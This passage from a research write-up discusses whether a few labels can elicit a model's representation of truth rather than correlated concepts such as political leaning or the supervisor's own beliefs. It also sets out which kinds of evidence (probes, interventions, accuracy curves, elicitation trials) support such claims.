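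One data set contained political claims labelled for both accuracy and political leaning, which were unrelated to each other. When the prompt asked whether a claim was accurate, nearly every method gave answers that matched the claim's political leaning better than its accuracy. In a set of mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Changing the tense of a solution instead lowered it by less than 2 points for most methods, presumably because tense is a weaker concept in the model.

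The one notable success was a probe trained on number comparisons, which distinguished malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 in a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Canavan and colleagues showed that a stronger concept can displace the intended one in a probe or a prompt, but they did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, so their results don't show how often this happens in a fine-tuned model.

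### Why sentiment is easier

Text rarely marks truth as openly and consistently as reviews mark sentiment. People state popular myths as confidently as facts, and knowing what a writer believes often helps predict the next word more than knowing whether the writer is right. A model could therefore represent the rival concept, what the writer believes, as strongly as truth.

Sentiment labels also differ from factual labels. Almost anyone can tell whether a review is favourable, and where readers disagree, as over a mixed review, there may be no hidden right answer for the model to represent. Mistakes about facts tend to follow shared beliefs, and a model trained on human text can learn these systematic errors.

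Sentiment can also be confused with related features, such as the tone of the last few words, but Donnelly and Roegiest could detect that confusion by adding "Wonderful" to the end of each sentence. Truth is harder to distinguish from the supervisor's beliefs, because the two differ only on questions the supervisor gets wrong, and the supervisor does not know which those are. Success with 11 sentiment labels is therefore weak evidence that 11 labels would elicit truth.

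### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it makes more likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron that tracks the concept | The model computes the concept or something close to it | Whether fine-tuning would use that neuron |
| A probe that is accurate on held-out data | A simple readout can recover the labels | Which of several correlated concepts it reads |
| An intervention that changes the output | The direction can influence behaviour | Whether labels would lead training to it |
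| A curve of accuracy against number of labels | Labels of this kind quickly single out something that fits them | What that something is, and the effect of wrong labels |
| Transfer to shifted data | The learner does not rely on any look-alike that the shift breaks | Look-alikes that survive the shift |
| A direct elicitation trial | This method and these labels bring out the concept in this model | Other models, supervisors and concepts |

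Several of these are more informative together. An early plateau in the accuracy curve, like the one for Yelp reviews, suggests that the labels pick out something the model already computes. If accuracy also holds up on data that distinguish the concept from the most likely alternative, that is much stronger evidence that the labels picked out the intended concept. Measuring the curve again with random label errors, and then with systematic errors at the same rate, would show how much the result depends on accurate labels.

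Of the items in the table, only an elicitation trial tests the claim itself, but its average score may not show whether the student has learned the truth or only learned to imitate its supervisor. If the supervisor answers 90% of the yes-or-no test questions correctly, a student that only imitates it also scores 90%, with every error on a question the supervisor got wrong. Trials should therefore report accuracy on those questions separately, since a student that has learned the truth would get them right.

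Testing such a claim requires someone who knows the right answers. Researchers can arrange this when the supervisor is a small model, or when experts check the work of novices. Canavan and colleagues warn that elicitation could fail unnoticed on tasks that nobody can check. Evidence would then have to come from similar tasks with known answers, and how far it applied would depend on whether supervisors made the same kinds of mistakes on both.
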